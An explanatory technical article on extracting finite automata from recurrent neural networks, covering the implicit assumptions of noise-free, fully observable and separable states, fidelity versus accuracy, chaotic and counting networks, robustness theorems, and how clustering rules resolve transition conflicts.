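# Noise-free and fully observable assumptions in automata extraction from neural networks

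## What automata extraction does and what it requires of a network

Automata extraction methods replace a trained neural network with a small state machine that behaves the same way. The network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can read as a procedure. A state machine is a diagram of circles and arrows that a person can follow by hand and a program can check. The methods developed around recurrent neural networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state vector, from each step to the next. McCulloch and Pitts linked networks of this kind to finite automata in 1943, in theoretical work on the nervous system. Researchers began extracting automata from trained networks around 1990 and still do so. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) turns a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models)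 into a recurrent network, then approximates that network with a weighted automaton, which scores a string by multiplying together one matrix for each symbol.

Most of the methods depend on three conditions that their inventors rarely stated. The observer must be able to read the whole state vector without error, the same state and input must always lead to the same next state, and the state vectors must fall into groups that the observer can tell apart. These conditions follow from how the algorithms work.

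### Two machines of the same form

A recurrent network consists of a state update f and an output map g:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t+1)),  y(t) = g(h(t))

Here h is the state vector, x the input and y the output. Training sets the weights, which determine f and g. Every sequence starts from the same initial vector h(0).

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite alphabet of input symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a subset of accepting states, and a transition function that assigns exactly one next state to each pair of state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines both DFAs and recurrent networks as machines with an alphabet, a set of states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. A DFA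 has finitely many states and outputs 0 or 1, while the states of a recurrent network are vectors of real numbers. Extraction has to reduce this infinite set of possible states to a finite one without changing the machine's behavior.

Parity makes a good small example. The task is to output 0 as long as the sequence contains an even number of ones, and 1 when the number is odd. Two units, a and b, are enough for a network that does this:

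a(t+1) = max(0, a(t) + b(t) − x(t+1))

b(t+1) = max(0, x(t+1) − a(t) − b(t))

The output is a + b, and the network starts at (0, 0). Working through the updates by hand gives every state vector that can ever occur:

| State vector (a, b) | Output | Next vector on input 0 | Next vector on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

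The three vectors form two groups, Even and Odd. The vector (0, 0) occurs after an even number of ones, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur after an odd number. Treating each group as one state reduces the table to a two-state DFA in which a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The two Odd vectors differ in that (0, 1) occurs only when the latest symbol was a 1, but this difference does not affect any later output.

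Trained networks have even more of this surplus. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 units on every parity sequence up to length 10 and extracted an automaton at each stage of training. They counted two input sequences as one state when both led to the same state vector. Early in training, the automaton grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each sequence. Later, the states merged until only finitely many remained, and at that point the network began to answer correctly on sequences of every length tested. The final automaton still had far more than two states, but a standard minimization algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine above.

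### The extraction recipe

In the doctoral thesis *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson (2006) surveyed the early literature and found four elements that the algorithms have in common. An algorithm partitions the space of state vectors into regions and treats each region as one automaton state. It runs the network on input sequences, records the regions and outputs that occur, and uses this record to build a table of transitions. Many algorithms then minimize the table by merging states that give the same outputs on every possible continuation.

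The best-known version uses a grid. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the output range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells for N neurons, and then searched the cells breadth-first. With q = 2, the parity network has four cells. The search starts in the cell of (0, 0). A 0 leads back to the same cell, and a 1 leads to the cell of (0, 1), which becomes a new state. From there, a 0 leads to the cell of (1, 0), another new state, and a 1 leads back to the start. From (1, 0), both symbols lead to cells already found, so the search ends with three states and six transitions. It never enters the fourth cell, around (1, 1). Minimization merges the two odd states, leaving the two-state DFA.

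Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight neurons and raised q as high as 10, which gives a hundred million cells. That is far too many to visit, so their search enters only the cells that the network reaches from its starting vector, and it stops following a path when the path re-enters a known cell. When several vectors land in one cell, the first to arrive represents them all. To choose q, Omlin and Giles start at 2 and increase it until the automaton classifies every training string correctly.

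Other algorithms replace the grid or the search. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) lists hierarchical clustering, k-means and fuzzy clustering as alternatives to the grid, and notes that most of the early work assumed that a well-trained network groups its state vectors into clusters matching the states of the smallest DFA for the task. Instead of searching, an algorithm can sample by running the network on ordinary data and recording the transitions that occur. Jacobsson points out that search always returns a complete and deterministic machine, whereas sampling can turn up a transition conflict, in which two vectors from the same region go to different regions on the same symbol. A deterministic result from search doesn't show that the network is free of such conflicts, because a search that follows only the first vector in each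 region never runs a second vector that might reveal one.

All of this is white-box extraction, which reads the state vectors. Black-box extraction uses only inputs and outputs. The algorithm runs the network on chosen strings, proposes an automaton, and looks for a string on which the automaton and the network give different outputs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) brought this approach to recurrent networks with the L* algorithm, although it also used an abstraction of the network's states.

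### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted machine can be judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it agrees with the network, whether or not the network is right, and by its accuracy, which is how closely it agrees with the task. The two measures differ once the network makes mistakes.

Suppose a network tracks parity correctly for the first 20 symbols and outputs 0 after that. On longer strings it is wrong half the time, because half of them contain an odd number of ones. The two-state parity automaton has perfect accuracy on those strings but only 50 per cent fidelity to the network. A larger automaton, with about forty states that track the number of symbols read as well as the parity, can reproduce the network's errors exactly, which gives it perfect fidelity but 50 per cent accuracy on long strings.

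Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 example strings from a random ten-state automaton and tested them on 1,000 random strings of length 100. The networks misclassified 4.61 per cent of the test strings on average, while the smallest extracted DFAs that fitted the training data misclassified 0.02 per cent. With only 300 training strings, the figures were 26.23 and 12.00 per cent. The extracted automata were more accurate than the networks, which suited Omlin and Giles's aim of recovering the original grammar. But because each string is either accepted or rejected, a DFA with almost no errors must disagree with the network on nearly every string the network misclassifies, or roughly 4.6 per cent of strings in the better-trained case.

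Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors on long strings to an internal representation that becomes less stable as the string grows. The extraction algorithm does not follow the state vector far enough to capture this drift, because each time a path re-enters a known cell, the algorithm goes back to the first vector it found there. The extracted automaton therefore leaves out errors that the network makes, even though it is presented as a description of the network.

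Jacobsson recommends measuring accuracy when the network is merely a tool for discovering the rules of a domain, and fidelity when the goal is to explain or verify the network. An engineer verifying a network is looking for its errors, which an accurate automaton leaves out. In 2006 Jacobsson found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy; most had used networks that performed well, where the two measures nearly coincide. Later work separates them. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019), for instance, reports them in different tables, with fidelity above 90 per cent for most of its models.

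### Seven implicit requirements

Jacobsson also asked what the existing algorithms demand of a network without saying so. He arrived at seven requirements, of varying strictness.

1. The network runs in discrete time. A finite-state machine moves in steps and cannot describe a network whose state changes continuously.
2. The network has clearly defined input, state and output nodes. Jacobsson's worry here is about randomly structured networks, in which these roles may be hard to assign.
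3. The observer can read the full state. Unobserved state nodes, or noise in the act of observation, would prevent the algorithm from partitioning the state space reliably.
4. The observer can set the state nodes explicitly. This applies only to search-based algorithms, and Jacobsson adds no further reason, but the recipe supplies one: after trying a 0 from some vector, the search has to go back to the same vector and try a 1.
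5. The network is deterministic. Otherwise, he writes, the same problem arises as with a state that the observer cannot fully read.
6. The weights stay fixed during extraction. Again he leaves the reason unstated. Further training would change f, and the finished table would mix transitions from several different networks.
7. The network preferably works on discrete inputs and outputs. The arrows of the extracted machine carry symbols as labels, and the machine has no means of representing a continuous quantity. Researchers can get round this by converting the data to symbols beforehand, as some did with financial data.

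He warned that he might have missed some essential requirements, because implicit requirements are by definition not readily apparent. He was also unsure how strong each requirement is, and suspected that modest improvements to the algorithms might remove some.

Randomness causes "the same problem" as incomplete observation, in his words, because either can make the same observed state and input symbol lead to different outcomes. Suppose the observer of the parity network can read unit a but not unit b. The vectors (0, 0) and (0, 1) then look identical, since a is 0 in both. When the input is 0, a stays at 0 from (0, 0) but changes to 1 from (0, 1). The observer sees two different outcomes for one state and one symbol, although the network contains no randomness. A network with a random update could produce the same pair of outcomes even if every unit were observed. So could a partition that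 is too coarse. Jacobsson notes that steps that are fully determined at the level of vectors may look random at the level of regions, because the partition discards information.

Three faults thus produce the same result in the transition table, a state with several outcomes, but they need different treatment. Splitting a region fixes a coarse partition, but it doesn't remove randomness in the update or recover a variable that the observer never recorded. When Jacobsson considered extending CrySSMEx, his own extraction algorithm, to noisy systems, the first difficulty he named was deciding whether a state with several outcomes needs splitting or is merely noisy.

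### Two meanings of separability

The seven assumptions do not include one that Jacobsson mentions elsewhere in the thesis, namely that training causes the state vectors to cluster. This assumption matters for interpreting "separable", which covers two largely unrelated requirements.

One requirement, the second item in the list, is that the observer can tell input, state and output variables apart. This concerns how the system is wired and arises before anyone examines the state vectors. In the parity network, a and b are obviously the state variables, because the equations carry them from one step to the next. The state variables are much less obvious in a transformer. Van Rossem and Saxe relied on the recurrent update to let transitions from merged states lead back to earlier states, and they caution that the automaton reading is "not as clearly applicable" to an architecture without such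 an update.

The other requirement is that the observer can tell automaton states apart, so that vectors with different futures end up in different regions. The equations do not guarantee this. Omlin and Giles observed that clusters tend to be well separated in networks that have learned their grammar well, but this leaves open what happens in networks that have learned badly, which an auditor might most want to examine.

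Jacobsson argues that extraction needs clusters that are coherent and well separated in function, and that their spatial separation matters less. In the parity network, the odd vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie about 1.41 apart, but each lies exactly 1 from the even vector (0, 0). Clustering by distance alone would therefore group (0, 1) with (0, 0) before grouping it with (1, 0), which would produce a transition conflict on the symbol 0. Automata theory has a precise version of the functional criterion, which Marzouk describes under the name of Nerode equivalence. Two strings belong to the same state if every continuation gives the same result after both. Van Rossem and Saxe checked their parity network against this standard and found that all 103,460 pairs of state vectors that merged during training agreed on all future outputs. Many other pairs also agreed but never merged, which left surplus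 states. These do no harm to the extracted machine because minimization removes them, but minimization cannot correct the error of a region that contains vectors with different future outputs.

### Why the requirements went unnoticed

For a long time researchers had little reason to worry about these requirements, because the simulated networks they studied met most of them automatically. Jacobsson lists the "golden properties" of simulated systems. Researchers can observe every variable of such a system, replicate results with arbitrarily high accuracy, and repeat experiments with little extra effort. They can also copy the system and send it to colleagues, perturb it in any way under controlled conditions, and study its internal workings without disturbing them.

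Jacobsson connects these properties to his list of requirements, and several match directly. Full observation makes the state readable. Exact replication requires that the same state and input give the same result. Being free to perturb the system includes being able to place it in any chosen state, which the breadth-first search needs at every step. Freezing the weights only requires switching off the training program.

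The early experiments easily met the noise-free and fully observable assumptions. According to Jacobsson, most of the networks were small, with few state nodes, and most of the tasks required only a yes-or-no answer about a string from an artificial language. The algorithms had perfect readings of the network's state, so the published results did not show how an algorithm that tacitly relied on such readings would behave without them.

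Simulated systems are not always noise-free, however, because programmers often add random noise to make them more realistic. Jacobsson counted this among the main obstacles to applying CrySSMEx more widely. Experimenters can control how much noise a simulation has and usually turn it off, but they lose that control outside the computer. Jacobsson observes that nobody can guarantee that two biological specimens are in the same state, so an experimenter who sees them respond differently to the same stimulus cannot be sure whether the stimulus or some uncontrolled part of the state made the difference.

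## When a continuous state space contains separate states

Extraction can fail even when a simulated network is noise-free and fully observable, because there may be no finite set of regions in which each region and symbol lead to exactly one next region. Whether such a set exists depends on the update f. Its existence can be proved or disproved for some networks, but for most trained networks the only evidence comes from numerical tests, which can mislead.

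### States defined by their futures

In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen called this the information-processing state and argued that every extraction technique should respect it. It amounts to the Nerode criterion applied to state vectors instead of strings. The empty string counts as a future input, so equivalent vectors also give the same present output.

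Every network's state vectors fall into classes of this kind. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) considered a network that exactly mimics a finite-state machine. They used these classes to reduce the network's uncountable set of state vectors to a finite set corresponding to the machine's states. In an arbitrary network, the number of classes may be infinite, and a partition of the space may not be able to follow their borders.

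No algorithm can test every future input sequence, so most instead put nearby vectors in the same region. This works for short sequences because, if f is continuous, two vectors that start close enough together will still be close after one step, or after ten. But the definition covers sequences of every length, and there may be no starting distance small enough for all of them.

There is a case in which closeness is enough, or nearly so. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider updates that shrink every distance by at least a fixed factor C below 1, whatever the input symbol s:

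|f_s(h) − f_s(h′)| ≤ C · |h − h′|

In a network of N units with values between 0 and 1, no two state vectors are more than √N apart, so after r symbols the distance is at most C^r · √N. With 16 units and C = 0.5, ten symbols bring any two vectors within 0.004 of each other. The state of such a network depends almost entirely on its latest inputs. Networks with small random weights behave this way before any training, and their state vectors already cluster by their most recent input symbols. Visible clusters are therefore poor evidence that training has produced states.

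A contracting network can't solve parity on long strings with any fixed margin between its two answers, because the first symbol affects the answer as much as the last. In the parity network, the vectors (0, 0) and (0, 1) stay exactly 1 apart on every input sequence. Any network that must remember something indefinitely has to keep some distances from shrinking, and without contraction, distances may also grow.

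### A map that defeats every partition

The simplest example of growth is a rule on the numbers from 0 up to 1 that doubles x and drops the whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). The rule takes no input, so each step counts as reading the same symbol. The output is 0 when x is below one half and 1 otherwise. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the rule discards the digit that crosses the binary point. The outputs are therefore the binary digits of the starting number, in order. Two different numbers differ in some digit, so no two points are equivalent, and each is a separate information-processing state.

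If the range is divided into 2^k regions of width 2^-k, a single step stretches each region to twice its width, so it covers exactly two regions. With four regions, for example, the one from 0.25 to 0.5 maps onto the two regions between 0.5 and 1. Splitting regions is the usual remedy for a coarse partition, but here every region has a transition conflict at every resolution. Starting the system more precisely doesn't help for long either. Two points a millionth apart are more than half the range apart after 19 steps, so their outputs separate in about 20.

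A breadth-first search would reveal none of this. Suppose the start is √2 − 1, whose binary digits begin 0.011010100. With four regions, the search finds three states and then re-enters the first, so it returns a deterministic three-state cycle with outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The sixth output is wrong, since the true value is 0. With eight regions, the search returns four states, and the first error comes at the ninth output. Finer grids can postpone the error but can't eliminate it. A finite automaton that reads one symbol repeatedly must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on its outputs repeat, whereas the digits of an irrational number never become periodic.

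A rational starting point does give a finite machine. Starting from 1/3, for example, x alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Any physical computer also gives a finite machine. If it stores 53 binary digits, it has used them all after 53 steps, and x then stays at 0. Jacobsson notes more generally that extraction in real-world domains always operates on something finite, so a finite-state description always exists in principle, though it may not be the smallest description available. For the doubling map, the finite-state description would describe the number format more than the rule.

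### Kolen's network

Kolen showed that recurrent networks can behave the same way. His example has three state units and takes no input. At each step the network multiplies the state vector by fixed weights and applies tanh to the result, which keeps every unit between −1 and 1. The output is A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise.

He started the network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the ball had stretched along one dimension. At step seven the points straddled the output boundary for the first time, so an observer who had assigned the whole ball to one automaton state would have seen that state produce both A and B. After ten steps the original shape was gone, after seventeen the points were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and by fifty they covered the set of vectors that the network visits in the long run. The greatest distance between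 two points grew exponentially until it reached the size of that set.

This behavior is known in dynamical systems theory as sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is one of the marks of chaos. During extraction, even points from the same very small region eventually move to several different regions, so the transition table looks random. Kolen thought it very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish such a deterministic system with many states from a truly nondeterministic one with few. This makes it seem even harder to solve Jacobsson's problem of deciding whether to split a state or call it noisy, because each split is justified but the splitting never ends. Jacobsson's algorithm, CrySSMEx, extracts only approximate rules when the system is chaotic.

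The experiment proves less about networks in use, because Kolen reports no training for this network and it has no language to recognize. It shows that a recurrent update can be chaotic, but not how often training makes it so. His criticism applies to claims that an extracted machine is faithful to the network, and he exempted engineers who want only a state machine and discard the network once they have it.

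Kolen describes an existing fix, in which Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the continuous state update with a step function and smoothed it only for training. The state vector can then sit only at the corners of a cube, as in a digital circuit. N two-valued units give at most 2^N corners, so the network is guaranteed to be a finite automaton. The designer has to build this into the network, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished one.

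### The rotating point

Kolen's second argument is about the observer's choice of regions. Formal language theory ranks languages by the kind of machine that can recognize them. DFAs recognize the regular languages. A context-free language may also need a stack, an unlimited store in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. A context-sensitive language may need a work tape whose length grows in proportion to the length of the input.

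Kolen asks the reader to imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. If the wheel makes a tenth of a turn between looks, the observer writes five r's, then five l's, then five r's, and so on. A sentence is a run of r's together with the run of l's after it. At a fixed speed, the two runs in a sentence differ in length by at most one, so one wheel produces at most three different sentences.

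Kolen then collects the sentences of a large population of wheels with different speeds. The resulting language contains runs of every length, and in each sentence the number of l's depends on the number of r's. No DFA can check this for unlimited lengths, but a machine with a stack can, so the language is context-free. Next he divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, without changing the wheels. The wheels now produce three runs of nearly equal length, and the collected language is context-sensitive and no longer context-free. Kolen and his colleague Jordan Pollack called this the observers' paradox, and took it to show that a physical system has no computational class independent of how someone observes it.

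However, the jump from one class to the other depends on the population. A single wheel produces at most three sentences with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite set of sentences is always regular. Extraction algorithms work on one network with fixed weights, so the paradox would not arise for them in this form.

Peter Tiňo raised a different objection in a personal communication that Jacobsson records. Kolen discretizes time as well as space, because the wheel turns continuously and the observer samples it. A recurrent network already moves in discrete steps, so its observer has no sampling rate to choose. Jacobsson accepts this as a potential flaw but thinks the underlying problem remains, because a partition of a continuous space differs from the space itself, and different partitions can give different results. The doubling map supports his view, since it runs in discrete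 time.

If a single wheel moves by a fixed irrational fraction of a turn at each step, every position is a separate state, as in the doubling map, even though the system is not chaotic. Two dots on the wheel stay the same distance apart, but the dividing line between outputs eventually falls between them, however close they are, and their outputs then differ.

### What robustness guarantees

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) proves that a network's state space must contain the separate regions that extraction needs if the network robustly performs the same computation as some finite automaton. Robustly means that the network still computes correctly when small amounts of noise disturb its state variables. The regions correspond to the states of the smallest DFA for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on discrete-time recurrent networks,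 describes them as closed sets that have nonempty interiors, do not overlap, and may leave parts of the state space uncovered. Each set can consist of all the vectors from which the network gives the same outputs as the DFA does from the corresponding state.

A rough argument derives these properties from tolerance to noise. Suppose noise can move a state vector anywhere within a distance ε and the network must still answer correctly on every continuation. Then all vectors within ε must share the same future outputs, so each state occupies at least a ball of radius ε. A bounded space of finite dimension has room for only finitely many separate balls of that size. Because the states' sets of vectors are closed, bounded and do not overlap, a gap of positive width separates any two of them. A grid whose cells are smaller than the narrowest gap never puts vectors from two states in one cell.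 The doubling map has no such balls, because even a displacement of a millionth changes the outputs within about 20 steps.

Casey's analysis therefore justifies the grid method under the stated conditions. As Tiňo, Horne and colleagues summarize it, a finite number of equal hypercubes can always cover the regions of equivalent vectors unambiguously. They also report that if the automaton has a loop, meaning that some symbol leads from a state straight back to itself, the network must have an attracting set for that symbol, toward which nearby vectors move. Small errors then die out as the symbol repeats.

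A further corollary is that a network with noise in its state variables can perform only finite-state computations, if it performs an algorithmic computation at all. Casey (1998) replaced the original proof of this corollary, which was technically incorrect, with a new one in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, also found that arbitrarily small noise reduces the computational power of analog models to that of finite automata.

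The theorem covers only networks that compute correctly despite noise. Every real computer rounds its numbers, but that doesn't bring every real network under the theorem, because in some networks the errors grow until the answers change. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues study networks that are right on short strings and wrong on long ones, and find regions that at first act as automaton states but gradually degrade as the same symbol repeats. It can still be possible to extract the correct automaton from such a network. Omlin and Giles, for example, extracted accurate automata from drifting networks.

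Robustness isn't necessary for extraction either. In the parity network, the sum s = a + b follows s(t+1) = |s(t) − x(t+1)|, so an error of 0.1 in s stays the same size. If the observer rounds the output to 0 or 1, a single error of this size never changes an answer, and the Even and Odd regions are easy to separate. But new errors at every step can accumulate until s crosses one half, so the network is not robust to continuing noise. Casey's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this network, even though it contains the two-state automaton.

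Someone studying an unfamiliar network also doesn't know whether the conditions hold. The theorem guarantees that a fine enough grid exists but doesn't specify how fine, so a failed extraction could mean that the grid is too coarse or that there is no automaton to find.

### Testing for a finite automaton

Blair and Pollack (1995) investigated this uncertainty experimentally in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, using a procedure that groups state vectors by the network's outputs instead of by distance. The procedure first divides the reachable state vectors into those the network accepts and those it rejects. It then splits any region in which a 0 or a 1 would send two members to different regions, and repeats. After n rounds of splitting, two vectors share a region only if they produce the same output now and after any sequence of up to n further symbols. The regions start out coarser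 than the information-processing states and approach them as the splitting continues.

Each round yields an automaton, usually with several possible transitions for the same state and symbol. Blair and Pollack prove that if the automaton ever becomes deterministic, it models the network exactly and the splitting stops. Another round could split a region only if two of its vectors went to different regions on the same symbol, and then the automaton would not be deterministic. If the network's language is not regular, the automata grow without end.

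A computer can't carry out the procedure on a continuous space, so Blair and Pollack replaced the space with a lattice of points and rounded each next state to the nearest point. The splitting always stops on a finite lattice, for any network. They therefore ran the procedure on two lattices, 200 × 200 and 500 × 500, and compared the sizes of the largest automata. Similar sizes suggest that the language is regular, and rapid growth suggests that it is not.

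Seven networks, each with two state units and 17 adjustable parameters, learned their training strings, which were examples from seven small regular languages that Tomita published in 1982.

| Network | States, 200 × 200 lattice | States, 500 × 500 lattice | States in the smallest DFA for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| N4, training strings just learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
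| N4, after further training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| N6, training strings just learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| N6, after further training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks appeared to be non-regular when they had just learned their training strings, although a DFA with at most five states would have fitted the same data. N4 and N6 became regular with more training, but N2, N3 and N7 still had not after 10,000 passes through the data. Success on the training strings therefore did not indicate whether a network contained a finite automaton.

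After 371 passes, the procedure extracted automata of up to 2,564 states from N4 on the finer lattice. One pass later, it stopped after three steps with four states, although N4's weights had moved by only 0.004 in total. So two networks with nearly identical weights can differ in whether separate states exist.

N5's state vectors form no obvious clusters, yet the procedure found a seven-state automaton.

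Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong empirical evidence but not a formal proof. Comparing two lattices can't distinguish an infinite set of states from a finite set too large for either. N5's state count fell from 21 to 7 as the resolution rose, which shows that the lattice can create spurious states. The rounding also changes the system, since it moves every state vector slightly at every step. The more serious limit is the number of lattice points needed for larger networks. The finer lattice has 250,000 points for two units. At the same spacing, the eight-neuron networks of Omlin and Giles would need about 4 × 10^21, and Blair and Pollack don't claim that their method is efficient in higher dimensions.

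The intermediate automata are still useful when a network's language is judged non-regular. Blair and Pollack could infer from the first few automata for N2 that the network accepts 10, 1010, 101010 and so on, and rejects every string ending in 1 or 110. These statements hold for strings of every length. Jacobsson concludes that researchers should ask how well a finite machine approximates the network, but he adds that nobody has a reliable way to tell whether errors come from a poor partition or from a language that no DFA can recognize.

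### Counting without chaos

Some networks lack a finite set of states because they have learned something useful that finitely many states cannot represent. The standard example is the language a^n b^n (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), which no DFA can recognize. A DFA would need a separate state for each value of n, because after n a's, only n b's complete the string.

A network can store n as a distance. For example, a number d can start at 1, halve on each a and double on each b, with the string complete when d returns to 1. After five a's, d is 1/32, and five b's bring it back to 1. If we divide the range of d into cells of width 2^-k, the counts from 0 to k fall into different cells, but every larger count falls into the cell next to zero. On the symbol b, the count k + 1 leaves that cell while k + 2 stays in it, which is a transition conflict. A finer grid separates more counts, but the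 cell next to zero always holds infinitely many.

The failure is milder than in the doubling map, where every region had a conflict at every resolution. Here only one cell has a conflict, and the extracted machine is correct for all strings up to a known depth. Each extra level of depth requires a constant number of additional states, whereas predicting k outputs of the doubling map from an arbitrary starting point takes 2^k regions.

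Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks with two recurrent units that learned to use this mechanism when trained to predict the next symbol in a stream of such strings. In one network, a's move the state vector toward an attracting point at (0.44, 0.03). The first b moves it close to a repelling point at (0.05, 0.41), and further b's push it outward until the last one carries it across the output boundary. Near the attracting point, each a multiplies the vector's displacement from that point by about −0.775. Near the repelling point, each b multiplies the displacement from that point by about −1.36. Both factors are negative, so the vector jumps from side to side. Their sizes are roughly reciprocal, so the b's undo the contraction produced by the a's.

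These networks' performance beyond their training data is evidence that they count rather than memorize strings. Networks trained on n = 1 to 11 often handled 12 and 13, and one reached 18. A DFA with a separate state for each training count would have failed at 12. Another network, trained by keeping random weight changes only if they improved its predictions, at one point went from n = 42 to n = 49 without having seen strings of the intermediate lengths. Similar networks learned a^n b^n c^n, which is context-sensitive. As they read the b's, they count down in one direction of the state space and up in another to prepare for the c's.

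None of this contradicts Casey. Twenty a's shrink the distance to about 0.6 per cent of its starting value, so small disturbances make the network confuse large counts, and it isn't robust. Wiles and colleagues concede this and compare the network to human speakers, who make mistakes on deeply nested sentences but whom linguists still credit with a non-regular grammar. The trained networks do fail at some finite depth. The one that reached a depth of 49 can be described exactly by a finite automaton with about 100 states. Wiles and colleagues prefer a description with four directions of movement, in which one rate of contraction matches one rate of expansion, because it is shorter and accounts for the generalization. An auditor who needs to know exactly where the network fails may still want the 100-state description.

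Another response is to stop building transition tables. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková use the network to compute every next state vector, and use regions only for prediction. They run the network on a training sequence, divide the state vectors into at most 300 regions, and count which symbols follow each region. Vectors in the same region can then move to different regions without causing a conflict, but the method still assumes that they all have the same probabilities for the next symbol.

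Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková tested it on strings of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, another context-free language. They measured average surprise per symbol on a scale where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is blind guessing among the four symbols. The best possible score was 0.477. Trained networks averaged 0.52 and the models built on them 0.51, compared with 0.68 for models built on untrained networks. Finding the next state still requires running the network, and they acknowledge that the gain means giving up a compact finite-state description.

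## How partitioning methods behave when states overlap

An algorithm that builds a transition table must fill in an entry for every region and symbol, even when the symbol sends state vectors from the same region to different regions. White-box methods handle these conflicts by different rules, several of which produce a deterministic machine that doesn't show them. Even a conflict that looks minor in the table can make the machine badly inaccurate.

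### One conflict, four rules

For example, suppose an observer runs the parity network on long random strings in which about one symbol in 32 is a 1, and groups the recorded vectors with k-means, which places k centers to minimize the total squared distance from the vectors to their nearest centers. The observer chooses k = 2 because the smallest DFA for parity has two states. But the network uses three vectors, and because k-means groups by distance, it puts (0, 0) and the rarer (0, 1) in one region, M, and (1, 0) alone in another, N.

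On the symbol 0, the vector (0, 0) stays unchanged, while (0, 1) moves to (1, 0). At these frequencies, of every 100 zeros that the network reads in region M, about 97 keep it in M and 3 take it to N. A 1 always leads to M from either region.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule from a 1998 paper by Schellhammer and colleagues that keeps only the most frequent transition for each region and symbol. Here the rule discards 3 per cent of the transitions in one table entry, but those were the only way into N. The resulting machine never leaves M, and it outputs 0 for every string because nearly all the vectors in M have output 0. The network outputs 1 after half of the long strings, so the fidelity falls to 50 per cent.

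The breadth-first search of Omlin and Giles would return the same machine from these two regions. It starts at (0, 0), lets that vector represent M, and finds that both symbols lead back to M, so it stops with one state. The majority vote begins with a table in which an observer could see the numbers 97 and 3, but the search never runs (0, 1), so it produces no evidence of a conflict. Omlin and Giles acknowledge that the order in which the search visits states can change the extracted automaton. They expect this to matter little, because minimization reduces many of the different automata to the same one, but that holds only for automata that accept the same strings.

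Another option is to keep both transitions. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) does this when merging two states. The result can be a nondeterministic automaton, which by convention accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. With M rejecting and N accepting, it would accept every string that ends in 0 and reject all others, regardless of parity. Keeping both transitions also discards the counts, so a transition that occurred 3 times has the same weight as one that occurred 97 times.

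The fourth rule is to split M according to where its vectors go on a 0. This gives three regions without a conflict, and minimization then produces the correct two-state machine. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's query-based method also refines its partition during extraction. Splitting works here because the conflict comes from a coarse partition, not from randomness in the update, but an observer can't tell which case applies from the counts alone.

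The counts also depend on the sample. If the sample had equally many ones and zeros, the same network and the same two regions would give a ratio of 67 to 33. A majority vote therefore describes the network's behavior on the sampled strings, and it could delete the transitions used by rare inputs that an auditor cares about.

### Clustering on the Tomita languages

Wang and colleagues tested k-means with the majority vote on Tomita's seven languages. For each language, they trained ten networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, starting each network from a different random state vector. They then extracted an automaton from every network with each k from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100 per cent for language 1, which contains only strings of ones, and 50 per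 cent for language 3, in which an even number of zeros must follow any odd run of ones. The average over all seven languages was 75 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on language 3 to small values of k, which force separate states into one cluster. The smallest correct automaton has five states, but the extracted one had six because it also reproduced the minimum string length in the training data. If all six are necessary, every run with k = 3, 4 or 5 had to fail, which accounts for 30 of the 65 failures. The other 35 runs failed despite having enough clusters. The parity example suggests that this can happen because k-means places its centers by distance and frequency, so it can split one automaton state across several clusters while leaving two others joined.

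For most of the languages, accuracy was poor and variable until k reached about 8. Extra clusters did little harm because minimization merges them, and extraction worked over a wider range of k for networks with more neurons. These results favor a large k, but a larger k requires more computation and leaves fewer recorded transitions per cluster, which makes each vote less reliable.

Wang and colleagues also present their results as an answer to Kolen, because the ten random starting vectors made little difference once k was large enough. But they trained a separate network from each starting vector, so their results don't test Kolen's concern, which was with neighboring vectors inside a single network.

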